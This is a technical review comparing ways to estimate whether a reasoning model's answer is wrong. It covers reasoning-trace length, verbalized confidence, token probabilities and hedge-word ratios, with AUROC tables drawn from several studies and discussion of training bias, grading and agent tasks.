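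Li and colleagues also checked whether the count of divergent tokens was just another measure of length. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to below 30% with 11 or more. When they divided the count by the length of the trace, accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the lowest tenth of traces to about 50% in the highest, so the count seems to reflect more than length. But they didn't include trace length among the scores they compared, so it is unclear whether running two extra models gives a better ranking than trace length, which is already in the usage report.

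### What each count requires

Leaving the prompt unchanged is convenient, and it can also avoid a loss of accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests on four mathematics competitions, three prompts that asked for confidence lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy from 57.5% to between 44.9% and 51.5%. With the simplest of the three, however, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 55.5%.

| Method | Prompt change | Trace text | Token count | Offline preparation |
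|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | None | Not needed | Needed | None |
| Forking tokens | None | Full text | Not needed | A token list from a model that reveals its probabilities |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | None | Full text, or summaries with less reliable results | Not needed | Two dictionaries from 90 unlabelled traces, and two thresholds, per model |
| Divergent tokens, writer and one outside model | None | Full text and the writer's next-token distributions | Not needed | A threshold for each model family |
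| Divergent tokens, two outside models | None | Full text | Not needed | A threshold for the pair of outside models |

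## Why do longer traces go with wrong answers, and when does the link fail?

Trace length works as a confidence score only when wrong answers tend to have longer traces. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this tendency, and each implies different conditions under which it would weaken. For example, if wrong answers have longer traces because hard questions need more steps, length should be of little use when all the questions are equally hard.

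### Question difficulty

Differences in question difficulty alone can make trace length look informative. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 5,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Suppose also that length is unrelated to correctness within each group. Over all 200 answers, trace length would still have an AUROC of 0.78, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. On the hard questions alone, the AUROC would be 0.5.

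Devic and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains the link, using 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems that a language model had rated for difficulty. OpenThinker2-32B got 86.3% of them right. The traces for its right answers grew longer with each level of difficulty, so difficulty does affect length. But within every level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

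Controlling for rated difficulty is imperfect because questions with the same rating can still differ in difficulty, and a question that one model rates as easy may be hard for another. Comparing several traces for the same question is a stricter control. In Mallappa's comparison of this kind, trace length did at least as well as a token-probability score with AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.625. Length often reaches 0.7 or 0.8 when the questions differ, so difficulty probably accounts for much of the link but not all of it. This comparison is rough, though, because Mallappa's model was much smaller than OpenThinker2.

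For a developer looking for errors among questions of varying difficulty, it makes little difference whether trace length reflects the difficulty of the question or the model's uncertainty about its answer. The distinction matters when the questions are all similarly hard, or when the developer wants to pick the best of several answers to one question.

### Training that favors long wrong answers

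Another explanation is a side effect of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

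Training then makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If a group has two right and two wrong answers, their advantages are +1 and −1. The penalty per token is then 0.002 for a 500-token wrong answer but only 0.0002 for a 5,000-token one. Among right answers, the shortest get the largest reward per token. Wrong answers could therefore grow longer than right ones even if the model was no more uncertain about them.

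The same paper also found this problem in PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. All five open-source PPO implementations it examined divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't include that division.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some evidence that the bias matters in practice. A model trained on both its right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on its right answers, and the extra length came disproportionately from wrong answers. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), harder training questions should strengthen the effect because the model gets more of them wrong.

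But wrong answers can be longer before any of this training. *R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. The base model's wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and its right ones 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 295 and 212. So most of the gap existed before GRPO, at least on this small sample and early in training.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also proposes a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers than training with GRPO. Devic and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to test whether the bias explains why trace length predicts wrong answers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another with Dr. GRPO, both on competition mathematics, then measured average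 AUROC on their ten datasets.

| Score | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.591 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.569 |

As an uncertainty signal, trace length improved slightly more without the bias than with it, so the bias can't be the main reason for the improvement. Verbalized confidence got worse with both methods. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so nothing in the training kept the stated confidence informative.

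The gains for trace length are small and uneven. Two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, account for about two-thirds of the Dr. GRPO gain. AUROC rose by an average of just over 0.01 on the other eight datasets, and it fell from 0.599 to 0.584 on the medical exam questions in MedQA.

Average lengths can also be misleading about how well the score ranks answers. On TriviaQA, wrong answers after GRPO averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795, a much wider gap than the 1,314 and 1,003 after Dr. GRPO. Yet AUROC was higher after Dr. GRPO, at 0.683 against 0.643. A few extremely long wrong answers raised the GRPO average, but the GRPO medians were only 836 characters for wrong answers and 631 for right ones.

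The larger reasoning models in the study give less clear evidence about the bias. The developers of Skywork-OR1-32B removed the division by length from their training, but the model's wrong answers on TriviaQA were still far longer than its right ones (4,601 characters against 2,666). They had started from a model trained on the traces of DeepSeek's R1, so Skywork-OR1 could have inherited the difference from R1, as Devic and colleagues acknowledge. The 7B experiment avoids this problem, but it has only one training run per method.

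### Does reasoning training create the link?

Devic and colleagues conclude that trace length becomes a useful score only after reasoning training. Its average AUROC was between 0.573 and 0.631 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, depending on the prompt, and between 0.651 and 0.756 for four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. iw-SFT had the highest average, although it was trained on only about 1,000 R1 traces and had no reinforcement learning of its own, so a model can apparently learn the link by imitation.

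The developers of OpenThinker2 used trace length as a stand-in for difficulty when they selected training questions. Devic and colleagues think this partly explains why length works so well as a sign of uncertainty for that model.

Althoubi disputes that reasoning training is needed for the link. On the competition problems in MATH-500, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning settings and 0.878 for four settings without reasoning, although Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link. The last column of the table is the MATH-500 figure minus the drop that Althoubi reports for four other benchmarks combined.

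| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

The two Gemma models are the most important cases because Althoubi describes them as having had no reasoning training, whereas Qwen3 with reasoning switched off still has the parameters of a model trained to reason.

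Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice datasets. An ordinary model may answer these questions in a few lines however hard they are, so length varies little. The model has to write out a solution to a competition problem, and harder problems need longer solutions.

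Format can't be the whole explanation, though. On multiple-choice questions from MedQA, with confidence expressed in phrases, length had an AUROC of 0.589 for ordinary Qwen and between 0.738 and 0.814 for the four reasoning models. The questions and format were the same for all the models, so the training must have made the difference. Althoubi's own results weakly support this, since every reasoning setting scored slightly above every setting without reasoning on the four other benchmarks. But all of Althoubi's open-ended questions were mathematical, so the study can't separate the effect of format from that of subject.

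Both sets of results make sense if length can predict errors only where it varies enough. In mathematics, it can vary for any model that shows its work, and reasoning training lets it vary on questions that an ordinary model would answer briefly. A prompt may do the same. When Devic and colleagues asked ordinary Qwen for its five best guesses, the AUROC of length on TriviaQA was 0.759, compared with 0.608 when they asked for one answer and a confidence. This suggests that training isn't the only way to create the link, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that, so the interpretation is a guess.

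### Are words of doubt just another measure of length?

Devic and colleagues think forking tokens are a main reason why trace length works as an uncertainty signal, and they suggest that reinforcement learning raises the entropy at these tokens because it encourages exploration. Words such as "wait" and "Aha" don't come from that training, since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote them in some of its solutions.

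Althoubi argues the reverse, that counting such words works because longer traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a count of hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. Althoubi then ranked the traces by hedges and by length, predicted the hedge ranks from the length ranks, and kept only the part that length couldn't predict. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by the length, a weaker correction, gave an AUROC of 0.611.

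For this model and these problems, the hedge count seems to add no information beyond length. But correcting for length can distort the result. It lowered Gemma 3 12B's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, more likely because of tied hedge counts than because extra hedging is a strong sign of a right answer. Most of Gemma's answers may contain the same number of hedges, perhaps none, and subtracting a length-based prediction from equal counts gives longer answers lower scores. Ties should be rarer in Qwen3's long traces, so its result is easier to trust.

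*U-Space* controls for length more simply, by sorting answers into ten groups of similar length, computing the AUROC within each group, and averaging the results. One of its scores counts the different uncertainty words in a trace.

| Model | Doubt words, all traces | Doubt words, similar lengths | Trace length, all traces | Trace length, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.701 | 0.521 |
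| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.604 | 0.544 | 0.677 | 0.527 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.634 | 0.586 | 0.678 | 0.523 |

Trace length has to fall close to 0.5 in this test because the traces in each group are about equally long. The word count also falls, but only to 0.586 for Magistral, so the words seem to carry some information beyond trace length in that model.

These results don't show whether the hedge-to-verify ratio that Pandey and colleagues proposed is useful. It is a different measure, and dividing by the number of checking words should cancel much of the effect of length.

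When *U-Space* subtracted the number of different certainty words from the number of doubt words, the AUROC fell to between 0.331 and 0.423, well below chance. Long wrong traces probably contain more words of every kind, including words of certainty. This is a reason for caution about the ratio, because its checking words could also partly reflect length. Calculating the ratio's AUROC among traces of similar length would show how much it adds beyond length.

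### Hard questions and confident mistakes

Trace length is less useful for spotting wrong answers when the model gets most questions wrong. The four reasoning models Devic and colleagues tested answered between 39% and 46% of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA correctly, and the AUROC of length was only 0.571 to 0.601. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they got about 90% right and the AUROC was 0.722 to 0.822. Across the ten datasets, the correlation between accuracy and the AUROC of length was 0.63 for R1-Distill, 0.66 for Skywork-OR1 and 0.74 for OpenThinker2, three of the four models. Verbalized confidence also tended to do worse on the harder datasets.

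Lucky guesses explain part of the decline on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses right writes the same kind of trace as one that guesses wrong, so no score based on its output can tell them apart. Althoubi works out the highest AUROC that such a score could reach if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With accuracy a and a chance rate c, the share of questions it knows is

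K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

and the ceiling is

AUROC ceiling = K ÷ a + ½ × (1 − K) × c ÷ a

The first term is the share of right answers that the model knew, and a perfect score would rank those answers above every wrong one. The second is the share that it guessed, and those would rank above a wrong answer only half the time. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on four-option science questions, so K is 0.181. About 53% of its right answers were guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. An AUROC of 0.65 would be much closer to the ceiling here than on open-ended mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare.

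Length also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes after a short trace. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date may give it after very little reasoning, and judged by length, the answer will look as reliable as a correct one.

Some questions have uncertainty that no amount of reasoning can remove. In the FolkTexts dataset, the task is to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold, given details such as age and education. Two people with the same details can have different incomes. The reasoning models got 71% to 75% of these questions right, but the AUROC of trace length was 0.564 to 0.693, lower than their accuracy alone would suggest.

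### Moving to a new kind of question

The AUROC of length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the four other benchmarks. Length was the only one of four representative scores to get worse in all eight settings. The drop reflects a weaker link between length and correctness on those benchmarks, not a trained method failing on new data, since nobody had fitted length to MATH-500.

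Combining several kinds of question may have made the loss larger. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B averaged 10,376 tokens on AMC, a mathematics competition, and got 90% right. It averaged 9,458 tokens on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and got 63% right. A single length threshold would tend to rate the competition answers as less reliable, although they were right much more often. A developer whose users ask about both subjects should set a threshold for each, or compare each trace only with others on the same subject.

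An AUROC of 0.93 for mathematics also doesn't guarantee that length will find errors in medical or legal answers.

### Padding the trace

A trace can also become longer without the model becoming less certain. *U-Space* first recorded Gemma 4's answers, without any reasoning, to 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow. It then filled the reasoning part with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, followed by the same answer. At every length, it checked that this answer was still the model's most likely continuation.

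A length-based score would make the answer "white" look very reliable after an empty trace and very unreliable after 20,000 tokens of counting. Some token-probability scores changed too. The summed negative log-probability rose because each counted number added a little to it, while averages moved toward the value for the counting, which was highly predictable.

The researchers wrote the padding themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common padding is in ordinary traces. A model could produce something similar if it got stuck in a loop or copied a long table into its reasoning, and a user could ask for padding on purpose, but the experiment didn't test these cases.

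In a related result with less extreme changes, Ozaki and colleagues found that telling models to avoid certain phrases made their reasoning considerably shorter, but changes in length were not consistently associated with changes in the probability of the chosen answer. Shortening a trace by instruction therefore doesn't reliably make the model more certain. The study measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether length would still have separated right answers from wrong ones.

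### Effort settings and adaptive thinking

The closest test of an effort setting is Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Across the five benchmarks, the models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens with reasoning and 1,405 without. Still, length ranked MATH-500 answers about equally well within each setting. Its AUROC was 0.868 with reasoning and 0.838 without for the 8B model, and 0.865 and 0.854 for the 32B model.

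A trace-length threshold wouldn't carry over between settings with and without reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 with reasoning and 1,200 without, so a 3,000-token limit would be strict with reasoning and generous without it. Mixing traces from both settings would be worse. Accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 84% without, so favoring the shorter trace in comparisons between the settings would often favor the wrong answer.

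Commercial effort settings probably need the same care, though this is an inference from Qwen3, whose switch only turns reasoning on or off. A provider's low, medium and high settings may limit the trace in other ways. Saving the effort setting with each token count would let an engineer compare counts from the same setting.

Adaptive thinking could make trace length a better or worse signal of wrong answers. If the model spends more tokens on questions that are difficult for it, length should remain informative and might even improve. But if it skips reasoning on, say, 60% of questions, those answers all tie at zero tokens, and length can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. These are predictions based on how the score works. A developer could test them by counting the answers with no reasoning tokens and checking a sample of those answers.

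### Token limits and training for brevity

Token limits can make length look better or worse than it is as a predictor of wrong answers. Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on hit that limit on 0.6% of its MATH-500 attempts and 9.2% of its attempts at the harder AIME problems. Most of the AIME attempts that ran out gave no final answer, and attempts without an answer made up more than a quarter of all those graded wrong. Including them makes length look better, because they are among the longest traces and always count as wrong. *U-Space* left out such responses, which is a fairer test because software can detect a missing answer without any confidence score.

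A low limit can have the opposite effect. Devic and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens in their main tests. Any traces that reached the limit would have the same length, which may have hidden differences between answers to the hardest questions.

Training for brevity could also change trace length. Devic and colleagues left out two models, Intellect-2 and L1, because their developers had trained them to control it. Even without such a goal, the training method affects length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing by length has little effect in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, but more in a related method called GSPO. In GSPO, right answers dominate the updates, and the model's responses become steadily shorter.

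Shortening traces doesn't necessarily make their length worse at ranking answers. In the small test in *R²PO*, its method reduced right answers to an average of 204 tokens and wrong ones to 282, compared with 212 and 295 for GRPO, so wrong answers were still 38% longer. If training shortens every trace by a similar proportion, the ranking should hold and only the threshold will need changing. If it pushes every trace toward the same length, the score will lose the differences it depends on. A provider could make either change in a new version of a model, so a developer needs to check the AUROC again after an upgrade, not just move the threshold.

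## Which score separates right from wrong answers best?

No score that needs only one answer from the model is best on every kind of question. For reasoning models, the average AUROCs of verbalized confidence, trace length and sequence probability are often within 0.03 of each other. On a single dataset the gap can exceed 0.1, and the best score can differ between datasets. It can also depend on how the prompt asks for confidence.

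### Verbalized confidence or trace length?

Devic and colleagues compared these two scores on the same responses from their four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models across ten datasets. The three prompts asked for a confidence phrase, a number from 0 to 100, or five guesses with a confidence in each. The table shows the average AUROC over the ten datasets, with an ordinary Qwen model in the last row.

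| Model | Phrase: stated | Phrase: length | Number: stated | Number: length | Five guesses: stated | Five guesses: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iw-SFT | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.741 | 0.714 |
| R1-Distill | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.651 |
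| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.693 | 0.631 |

Averaged over the three prompts, trace length ranged from 0.026 below verbalized confidence, in R1-Distill, to 0.022 above it, in OpenThinker2. Which method did better, and so which one a researcher would recommend, depended on the prompt. Trace length beat verbalized confidence in all four reasoning models with the phrase prompt, but only in OpenThinker2 with the number or five-guess prompts. Trace length averaged about 0.72 with both the phrase and number prompts, while verbalized confidence rose from 0.685 with phrases to 0.740 with numbers.

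The kind of question made a bigger difference. With the number prompt, verbalized confidence led in all four reasoning models on FolkTexts, the income-prediction task, by 0.031 to 0.164. It also led on NonambigQA, which has short factual questions, by 0.047 to 0.089. Length led in all four on a version of the MMLU-Pro exam questions without multi-step problems, by 0.015 to 0.071. Age and education don't determine a person's income, and a model can presumably take that into account without writing a longer trace, which would explain why verbalized confidence works better on FolkTexts.

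For the ordinary Qwen model, verbalized confidence was ahead by 0.062 to 0.106, depending on the prompt. Two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models mostly followed the pattern of the larger ones, although length also beat numerical confidence in both. OpenThinker3-7B, one of the two, had an AUROC of 0.370 for confidence phrases on FolkTexts, so its more confident answers there were wrong more often.

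Pandey and colleagues found a larger advantage for verbalized confidence over trace length. They tested seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using 300 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning puzzles), 300 from MMLU-Pro and the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Across the 21 pairs of model and benchmark, the mean AUROC was 0.745 for verbalized confidence and 0.696 for trace length. Their prompt asked for a percentage, so the result agrees with what Devic and colleagues found when models gave their confidence as a number.

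### Do token probabilities do better?

In separate runs with a prompt that asked only for an answer, Devic and colleagues compared sequence probability with trace length and two counts of forking tokens. These are the averages over the same ten datasets:

| Model | Trace length | 50 forking tokens | Sequence probability | Best single token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.724 |
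| Skywork-OR1 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.711 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.630 | 0.579 |

Sequence probability beat length by only 0.016 and 0.018 in the two reasoning models, but it was ahead on all ten datasets in both, so the advantage is probably real. It was largest on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the two datasets with free-text answers, where it ranged from 0.024 to 0.044.

This sequence probability covers the whole response, including the reasoning trace, so it already contains much of the information in trace length. The small lead is roughly what the probabilities add beyond length. That lead is little evidence about how the probability of the final answer alone would perform. In experiments by Grünefeld and colleagues, measures taken from the trace generally predicted correctness better than those taken from the final answer. On school mathematics, the trace measures alone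 had AUROCs of 0.722 to 0.787, at most 0.021 below the full set of measures.

The last column makes single tokens look better than they would on new questions. For each dataset, Devic and colleagues picked the one of 50 tokens with the highest AUROC on that dataset, and they needed to know which answers were right to do so. "Maybe" was the best token for OpenThinker2 on seven of the ten datasets, so counting "maybe" on every dataset might work almost as well for that model. For Skywork-OR1, the best token was usually "perhaps".

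Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in 80 models, using the MMLU-Pro exam questions. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and hedged wording if the model was unsure. This let them compute three scores from each response:

- the stated number
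- the geometric mean of the token probabilities
- "judged hedging", a rating of how certain the response sounds, from another model that reads it with the number removed

Their results for the Qwen3 models show how much reasoning can change the ranking of the scores. The table averages the AUROCs of six models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

| Reasoning | Stated number | Token probability | Judged hedging |
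|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.709 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| On | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.763 |

Token probability went from last place to first when reasoning was on. The score is a geometric mean, which, unlike a sum of log-probabilities, doesn't automatically fall as the response gets longer, so the lead can't come from adding up more tokens. The two rows cover different mistakes, though, because reasoning also made the models much more accurate. Tao and colleagues also discarded responses that ran out of tokens before giving an answer, which was a particular problem for reasoning models.

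### Words of doubt, in full traces and in summaries

Across all 80 models, judged hedging came first, with an AUROC roughly 10% higher than the next-best score. Tao and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the other two. Their results for individual models don't support that for the stronger ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Judged hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
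| Mistral 7B | 0.263 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.396 | 0.596 | 0.577 | 0.767 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.755 | Not available | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.841 | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.776 | Not available | 0.741 |

Much of judged hedging's average lead comes from the weak models. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty, and that the judge tended to rate such responses as very uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the judge was partly detecting badly formed responses. That is useful with a 3-billion-parameter model, but a developer whose model follows instructions shouldn't expect the same benefit. Judged hedging also needs a second model to read every response.

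Pandey and colleagues proposed the hedge-to-verify ratio, which needs no judge. The table gives mean AUROCs for this ratio and two other scores, separately for the four models with full traces and for Claude, Grok and Gemini, which returned only summaries.

| Score | All 21 combinations | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
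| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

With full traces, the ratio outperformed length by 0.093, a much larger gain than Devic and colleagues got by counting forking tokens. This suggests that comparing words of doubt with words of checking provides information that a plain count of doubtful words doesn't. With summaries, the ratio's advantage over length almost disappeared, and verbalized confidence scored slightly higher than both.

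Part of the change comes from Gemini, where the ratio hardly varied across the sparse summaries. Pandey and colleagues say this gave length an advantage on that model. They list the trace itself as the input for the length score, so for these three models "trace length" was probably the length of the summary. Ranking the answers by the number of reasoning tokens in the usage report might give a different order.

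Pandey and colleagues also looked at responses whose trace or summary contained no hedge markers. Of 1,384 such responses, 96.1% were right, compared with about 80% of all responses. Hedge markers were absent from 35.4% of summaries but only 17.7% of full traces, probably because the summarizer removes some of the doubt. For Claude, 53.3% of responses had no hedge markers, and 98.1% of those were right. For Grok, the figures were 50.9% and 94.8%. Only seven of Gemini's 775 responses had none, and three of those were wrong.

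These results are encouraging for anyone who can get summaries from Claude or Grok. Many answers had summaries that expressed no doubt, and most of those answers were correct, even though the ratio's AUROC was lower with summaries than with full traces. The results apply only to the summaries these models returned at the time.

### When the task takes many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching for documents and then deciding what to do next. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents at every step how confident they were in the current action and how likely they were to complete the whole task. They compared two scores, the stated chance of success and the product of the step confidences so far, with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

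The agents had at most six steps to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, and 50 steps to do chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The AUROCs measure how well each score, taken at every step, predicted whether the agent would succeed at the task.

| Task and model | Step number | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
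| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.755 | 0.533 | 0.732 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.768 | 0.293 | 0.662 |

On HotpotQA, both confidence scores ranked runs somewhat better than the step number, but only the product's lead remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step number was no better than chance, at 0.495, and both confidence scores clearly beat it. On ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated chance of success by at least 0.2, for much the same reason that trace length works there. Successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue toward the limit. Qwen3.5 averaged 16.3 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 96.7% of the time. On the hardest type, it averaged 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

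Llama's 0.293 means that it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. Pooling all the steps probably makes the score look worse than it is. Llama became more confident as a run went on, and the long runs were mostly failures, so failing runs supplied most of the late, confident predictions. The score might rank runs better if predictions were compared only at the same step.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a much better result for verbalized confidence. At an agent's final step, verbalized confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across 15 model-benchmark combinations and beat scores based on token probabilities. Timing could explain much of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues, since most of the predictions in their study came earlier. At the final step, the agent has a full record of the task, including whether its plan worked. Verbalized confidence therefore seems more useful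 for checking a finished task than for deciding whether to stop one halfway.

The total number of steps has the same restriction. On HotpotQA, adding it to the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but the total is known only after the agent finishes, and it partly reveals the outcome. Of the runs that took exactly three steps, 77.1% succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit, often without giving an answer. Similarly, the length of a reasoning trace is a legitimate score once the trace is complete, but a system that must decide whether to stop a trace early can use only the tokens written so far.

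### How grading can favor a score

AUROC also depends on how researchers grade answers as right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 without systematically favoring any score. If grading errors and a score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length, that score can look better or worse than it is.

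Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Under ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, precision is 1/6 because one of the answer's six words matches the reference, and recall is 1 because the reference's only word appears in the answer. The F1 score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/6 + 1), or 0.29. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the grader marks this right answer wrong because it is a full sentence. Any uncertainty method that rates short answers as more reliable then appears better at separating right from wrong answers, because it ranks this one low.

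Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, on four datasets and four models. Answer length looked competitive as an uncertainty score even when the graders compared meanings, but it came last when another language model graded the answers. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model grades matched theirs most closely.

This problem probably doesn't explain why trace length did well for Devic and colleagues, because eight of their ten datasets are multiple choice, a language model graded the answers, and a long trace can lead to a one-word answer. However, their grader, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is closely related to every model they tested. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to produce the confidence score, though the risk is limited here because the grader had the reference answers.

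Answer keys contain mistakes too. Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 responses without hedge markers that the key had marked wrong. Only 8 were clear errors by the model. In 30 cases, the key was wrong or the answer was in an unexpected format, and the other 16 questions were ambiguous. They put the group's corrected accuracy at 99.4%. That figure is biased upward because they didn't check the answers marked right. Correcting the key for the responses with hedge markers would raise their accuracy as well. A confident right answer that the key marks wrong lowers the AUROC of every good score. As models become more accurate, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

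### What lucky guesses do to the numbers

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit the AUROC that any score can reach. Althoubi derives this ceiling from accuracy and the number of options, and gets 0.735 for Gemma 3 12B on science questions. The ceiling matters most when comparing AUROCs from different benchmarks. With the number prompt, OpenThinker2 got 84.2% of the four-option medical questions in MedQA right, which gives a ceiling of 0.969. It got 71.9% right on FolkTexts, which has only two options, for a ceiling of 0.805. Trace length had an AUROC of 0.784 on MedQA and 0.641 on FolkTexts, which is about 61% of the way from chance to the ceiling on MedQA and 46% on FolkTexts. Guessing therefore explains part of the difference, but trace length did worse on FolkTexts even relative to the ceiling.

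These ceilings are rough because the formula assumes that the model either reliably gives the right answer or picks at random. A model does neither when it can rule out two of four options, or on FolkTexts, where it makes an informed prediction that may still be wrong. Two scores that rank the same answers have the same ceiling, so guessing can't explain which one performs better, though it does narrow the gap between them.

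### Which differences are large enough to matter

An AUROC advantage of 0.02 means a score puts two more of every hundred right–wrong pairs in the correct order. On one dataset, a difference this small could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and 220 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. With 300 questions and about 60 wrong answers, which is typical for Pandey and colleagues, the standard error is between 0.03 and 0.04. Averaging over many datasets and comparing two scores on the same answers both reduce this error.

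Small changes in the setup can matter as much as the choice of score. In Skywork-OR1, trace length averaged 0.720 in one experiment by Devic and colleagues and 0.693 in another, which used the same prompt and datasets but raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and the token limit from 4,096 to 8,192. That difference of 0.027 is larger than the 0.018 by which sequence probability beat length in that model.

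The gap of 0.006 between the hedge-to-verify ratio and verbalized confidence is therefore no reason to choose one over the other. Sequence probability's lead over trace length is more consistent, but a gain of less than 0.02 wouldn't justify moving from a commercial model to a self-hosted one. Three differences are large enough to act on:

- For the ordinary Qwen model, verbalized confidence beat length by at least 0.062.
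- With full reasoning traces, the hedge-to-verify ratio beat length by 0.093.
- In Skywork-OR1, asking for a number instead of a phrase raised the AUROC of verbalized confidence by 0.084.

### Models and tasks nobody has compared

Devic and colleagues tested reasoning models derived only from Qwen2.5, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may be specific to that family. The commercial models that Pandey and colleagues compared are older than GPT-6.2 and the Claude 5 series. None of these studies tested trace length on these newer models, although they return a count of reasoning tokens with every answer. None computed all four scores (verbalized confidence, sequence probability, trace length and the hedge-to-verify ratio) from the same responses, so a full ranking would have to combine results from different models and questions.

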